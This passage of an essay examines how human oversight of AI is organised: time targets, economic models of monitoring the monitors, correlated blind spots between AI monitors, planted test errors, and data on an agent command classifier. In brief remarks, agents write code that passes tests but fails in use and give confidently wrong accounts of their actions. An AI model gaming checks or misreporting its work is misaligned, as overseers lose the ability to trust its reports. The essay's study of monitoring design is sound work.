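Software also tracks the employees who oversee AI. Wilmers and colleagues followed individual employees' output as they adopted new tools. Anthropic found that its own staff's average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic published these figures as research, which doesn't show that managers use them to judge anyone. But a manager who treated every intervention as a delay could easily make the intervention count a target. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that performance reviews would include questions about their use of AI. Such questions reward employees for using an agent but not necessarily for checking it.

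Developers are in a much better position than moderators to resist a bad target. The Verge reported in 2019 that moderators at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix earned $28,800 a year, while the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay for software developers at about $133,000 in 2024. Inflation explains only a small part of that gap. Developers also tend to have managers who understand why a review took all day. They can often fix the cause of an error themselves, whereas a moderator usually can't change an AI that keeps making the same wrong suggestion.

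Some developers lack this power. One person Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used agents that another team had set up, and thought that team had chosen the model. Junior staff have less standing to object, and junior roles now make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring.

### Who checks the checker

A company that distrusts its overseers can hire someone to check them, but then it has to trust the second person. Economists have studied this problem formally. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole considers an owner, a supervisor and a worker who might collude:

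1. The owner sees the worker's output but can't tell whether it reflects hard work or easy conditions.
2. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the conditions. The supervisor can hide this proof but can't forge it.
3. When conditions are easy, the worker can take it easy too, as long as the owner doesn't find out. The worker therefore gains if the supervisor hides the proof, and would pay for that with money or favours.
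4. To prevent this, the owner must reward the supervisor for producing the proof by at least as much as the worker would pay to hide it.
5. Because such rewards are expensive, the owner also changes the worker's contract so that hiding the proof is worth less, even if this means accepting less output.

Suppose Dana's team leader can prove that Dana has been skipping photographs, and a report would cost Dana a €300 bonus. Dana would pay up to €300 to keep the team leader quiet, so an honest report has to be worth about that much to the team leader. If the bonus were €100, about €100 would be enough. Increasing what an overseer stands to lose therefore also makes it harder to keep the people above her honest.

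The people who choose the settings for software have their own interests, even though the software itself can't be bribed. A vendor that sells the depot both the labelling AI and the scoring program has an incentive not to sell a scoring program that reveals how often the AI is wrong.

David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) deals with laziness instead of collusion. If workers nearly always do their job, a monitor can report "all fine" without looking and nearly always be right. In Rahman's solution, the principal (the person at the top) secretly orders a worker to lapse now and then, and rewards the monitor for reporting it.

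A simplified version shows what this costs. Looking at a case costs the monitor *c*, and a share *p* of cases contain an ordered lapse. The monitor earns *b* for reporting one and pays a fine *f* for a false report. Looking is worth *pb* − *c* on average, while always reporting "all fine" is worth nothing, so the reward must satisfy

*b* ≥ *c*/*p*

A monitor could also report a lapse every time without looking, which is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*f*. To make looking at least as good as that, the fine must satisfy

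*f* ≥ *c*/(1 − *p*)

If checking a case costs 10 cents of the monitor's time and 1% of cases are planted, the reward has to be at least €10 and the fine just over 10 cents. With one planted case in 1,000, the minimum reward rises to €100. The principal also has to keep ordering a few mistakes, so the workforce can never be error-free.

The company might test the depot's senior checker by telling Dana to clear a dummy parcel with a visible bulge, then seeing whether the checker reports it. Airports plant fake guns in luggage to test screeners, but this would test the person who checks a screener's work. The company would have to exclude the parcel from Dana's score, or she would lose points for following instructions.

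Both models assume that the person at the top wants to know about failures. This is doubtful if someone at the top chose the six seconds, and no reward for the senior checker will fix that problem.

### When the two AIs share a blind spot

A deployer could instead have a second AI recheck what the overseer approved. Suppose the overseen AI handles 10,000 items and gets 5% of them wrong, making 500 errors, and the overseer misses 20% of those, or 100. The number of errors that get through then depends on how many of these 100 the second AI catches.

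| Monitoring system | Misses caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Only times the overseer | 0 | 100 |
| Catches 80% of the misses | 80 | 20 |
| Shares the overseen AI's blind spots and catches 20% | 20 | 80 |

Two AIs can share blind spots if they were trained on similar data, come from the same developer or are given the same photograph. For example, if a battery's bulge faces away from the camera, both will miss it.

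A vendor could truthfully sell the system in the last row as "80% accurate at finding errors". Suppose the 400 errors that the overseer catches are easy and the 100 she misses are hard. A monitoring system that finds 380 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones has found 400 of the 500, or 80%, but the overseer had already caught 380 of those. Before buying such a system, the deployer should test it on errors that its own overseers have missed.

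A test of the monitoring system also needs to count false alarms. If the system wrongly flags 1% of the 9,500 correct items, somebody has to look at 95 false alarms. An independent system would also flag 80 real errors, but one that shares the AI's blind spots would flag only 20, and whoever reads its alerts may soon stop taking them seriously.

People and machines can also miss the same things. Anthropic tested an automated check on its 1,053 dangerous commands, and the check let 116 of them through. The testers caught six of those 116, but they would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the check's.

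### Distrust at every level

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Johann Laux assumes that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He takes his remedy from democratic government, which makes officials give reasons, limits their terms, has them decide together and lets courts review their decisions, so that it doesn't depend on their being trustworthy. These principles apply to powerful people as well as junior ones, whereas the depot's scoring program checks only Dana.

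Gaube and colleagues, including Laux, divide oversight into layers, which makes this easier to put into practice. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, as Dana does. Systemic overseers look at many outputs and can retrain the AI or reorganise the work. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so. At the depot, catching a single battery is a real-time task, but choosing the pace is a systemic decision, and a systemic overseer should have to defend it.

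### Independent answers and planted errors

To tell whether its overseers catch errors, a deployer needs some correct answers from a source other than the overseen AI. The depot could open a random 1% of Dana's parcels, or 42 in a shift of 4,200. At five minutes each, that takes three and a half hours a day. If the AI gets 5% of labels wrong, the depot would find about 44 wrong labels in 21 working days, enough to estimate the share Dana catches to within about 15 percentage points. Pooling results from ten checkers would give a much better idea of whether six seconds per parcel is enough.

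Having a second person look at the same photograph would take less effort, but that person would miss whatever the camera missed. One of the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gives the same task to two agents and feels more confident when they agree. This also takes little effort, but it would likewise miss mistakes that both agents tend to make.

Many jobs involve judgments that can't be checked against a known answer, such as whether a post was a joke or how many days a patient needed in a nursing home. Several people can judge such cases independently, and the deployer can record how often they disagree. If good reviewers disagree on 8% of posts, a manager shouldn't punish a moderator for scoring 94% instead of 96%.

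Planted errors avoid this difficulty because the deployer knows the answer in advance. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a very large test of this kind, with two features that other deployers could copy. First, the researchers changed only the text that testers saw, so nothing dangerous could happen. Second, each tester faced one planted command, so the result measures the safeguard to within about two percentage points but is very weak evidence about any individual. If most people fail such a test, the task is probably at fault.

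Most of the work is in making realistic fakes and retrieving them safely. A harder problem is that staff may feel tricked, and people who feel unfairly treated under surveillance are more likely to break rules. Employers can tell staff that tests occur, without saying when, and can use the results to adjust the pace before using them to judge anyone. If failing a test could end someone's contract, colleagues would also have good reason to warn each other about the fakes, which is the kind of collusion Tirole describes.

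### Asking how people decided

People tend to check more carefully when they expect to explain their reasoning to someone whose view they don't know. A developer interviewed in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study read and approved every line of an agent's code on serious projects, because colleagues would later make decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how it worked. The developer expected questions from people who would notice a bad answer, and did this checking without any software scoring it.

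The depot could imitate this by having a senior checker ask Dana about three decisions a week. At ten minutes per decision, doing this for a team of 20 would take the senior checker ten hours a week. The conversations might also make the job better. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, the psychologists and computer scientists who checked an AI's grading wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI decided, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. The researchers drew twelve considerations for oversight interfaces from these wishes and from research on work design, which studies how tasks and relationships affect people's motivation. Banks would also bring in the AI's developers, because each group knows things about errors that the other doesn't.

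Process is easy to fake if software measures it. If the depot rewards Dana for zooming in on photographs, she will zoom in whether or not she is examining them. Developers who require passing tests face a similar risk, because an agent may write code that passes the tests but fails in use. So the senior checker should ask Dana to explain her answers on particular parcels, and the company should still compare her answers with what the parcels contained.

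### Time budgets

Unlike a time target, a time budget guarantees the overseer a certain amount of time per item and doesn't penalise her for using it. The deployer can set it by measuring how many planted errors people catch at several speeds, then deciding how much an additional catch is worth. At the depot, allowing thirteen seconds per item instead of six would take more than twice the staff.

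If the company can't do that, it can send people fewer items. At Anthropic, where reading everything would take at least half the working week, somebody has to choose what to leave unread. Managers who make that choice openly can be asked about it later, but if they leave it to each employee, the employee may be blamed for skipping something important.

More time helps only if people use it well. Even the freshest of Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so more breaks alone wouldn't have made that check reliable. The safety driver in Tempe had all the time she needed but watched a television show. Boredom was also a problem for the tutors who reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. They had to give feedback on at least five a week and found the load mostly tolerable, but Faas and colleagues report that they disliked the repetition. A filter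 that let them choose which conversations to focus on made the work more stimulating.

### Protected overrides

An overseer needs to be able to say no without losing pay or standing. EU law gives some overseers on labour platforms this protection, and other employers could write a similar promise into their contracts. Direct evidence that such protection would improve checking is hard to find. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands, which suggests that people do push back when the question seems worth their attention. But those users work for themselves or their own teams, and they may reject a plan because they don't like it rather than because it is dangerous.

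Protection will lead to some unnecessary holds at the depot. It could also shelter a checker who reverses labels at random. To detect this, the company can audit overrides and confirmations at the same rate, judge both against independent answers and look at a long run of decisions before drawing conclusions. It should also weigh the two kinds of mistake differently, because wrongly clearing a parcel may start a fire, while a wrong hold only delays it.

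Overseers may still stop objecting if their objections seem to change nothing. Faas and colleagues gave their tutors six interface changes in the last weeks of the study. One let tutors share conversations, and they valued the sense of community this created, but it did not remove their doubt about whether their interventions mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that this was a problem with the oversight itself, because the tutors had no way to see their feedback change the assistant or help a student. Similarly, however Dana's screen is redesigned, she can learn whether the parcel she held contained a damaged battery only if someone opens it and tells her.

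### Recording the managers too

If an investigator is going to read Dana's key presses, the company should keep equally good records of the AI and of her managers. The AI's records should include the version in use, the label it gave and its confidence in that label. The company should also record which managers set the time target, when they set it, and what they knew about the errors people miss at that speed. In Tempe, the car's log let investigators explain the software's failure as well as the driver's.

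Storage is cheap, but the company has to decide who may read the logs and when to delete them. Equal logging could easily become an excuse for more surveillance of everyone. Managers can also avoid being logged in ways Dana can't, such as by agreeing on a target by phone. That would be less attractive under a rule that no target takes effect until someone has signed a written reason for it, which the overseers it applies to can read.

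A useful log of an agent's work has to include the commands the agent ran as well as the reasons it gave, because its own account may be wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent's explanation for its actions was wrong about 10% of the time and always sounded confident.

### An executive who answers for the target

A signature helps most if it belongs to someone who can change the target. Britain has applied a similar idea to banks since 2016. Banks must name senior managers for particular responsibilities, and regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that a supplier was ready for a computer migration, which ended up locking customers out of their accounts. A platform executive who never asked what pace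 a moderation contractor demands would be in a similar position.

One fine, issued several years after the failure, is weak evidence that the rule prevents failures. Named executives may also become cautious and slow, or the company may name someone with a senior title but no budget, who would take the blame without being able to fix the problem. The depot should therefore name whoever controls staffing. Laux's idea of limited terms could also apply to the target. If the six-second limit expired every six months, the executive would have to look at the latest catch rates before renewing it.

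### Letting outsiders in

An executive who answers only to other executives may not face the hard questions that outsiders with access to the company's records could ask. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how well people can oversee what agents do on the company's systems. It also describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents.

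Such evaluators could serve as a forum in Bovens's sense, provided they can question the company and publish their judgements. But they would need the company's consent to be there, whereas a government bank examiner represents an authority with legal powers over the bank. An evaluator who expects to need access again may soften a criticism. Rules on access and publication that the company can't change alone would reduce that risk.

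Embedded evaluators could learn a lot about layered oversight from how many agents each employee supervises and how many planted errors employees catch at that load. A parcel depot is too small to host a resident team, but the airline that carries its parcels could demand the same figures, send someone to open a few boxes, and stop accepting parcels if the results were bad.

### Taking the person out

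Oversight sometimes works better with fewer people. Anthropic used its experiment to argue for "auto mode", in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) replaces the user's approval of each command. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers had also checked every command, the two together would have stopped 943. Human review would raise the share stopped by about half a percentage point, while requiring the user to answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

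Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains from fewer interruptions, so it has an interest in this result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have paid more attention. Even if they had tripled their catch rate, they would have stopped only about 41% of the dangerous commands.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is less certain. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. The harm was graded by a model, which could miss the same harms as the classifier. In adversarial tests by Apollo Research, the classifier at first missed 12% of attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

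Anthropic keeps people in some layers of oversight. Claude Code resumes asking for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users can still reject plans, which they do far more often than they reject commands. This moves people to the decisions where they seem most useful.

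If planted tests showed that Dana caught hardly any batteries that a second, independent sensor missed, the company could similarly drop her key press and employ her to open the parcels the sensor flags. She would no longer take the blame for a decision she could barely influence. In the TRADESAFE survey, more people blamed the company's leadership or safety department when nobody had reviewed the AI's work. The company would also have to keep opening a random sample of parcels, because both machines might miss a new kind of damage.

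Catch rates are a poor reason to remove people from decisions about someone's job, income or medical care. A driver accused of fraud needs somebody who can listen to an explanation, and a patient may need somebody who can see that the prediction doesn't fit their case. An experiment with planted commands doesn't measure how well people do this, and the law requires a person in some of these cases.

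The depot could also remove the program that times Dana. Timing alone catches none of the errors she misses, and may lead her to miss more. The company could keep an alert for impossibly fast confirmations and spend the rest of the money on opening parcels.
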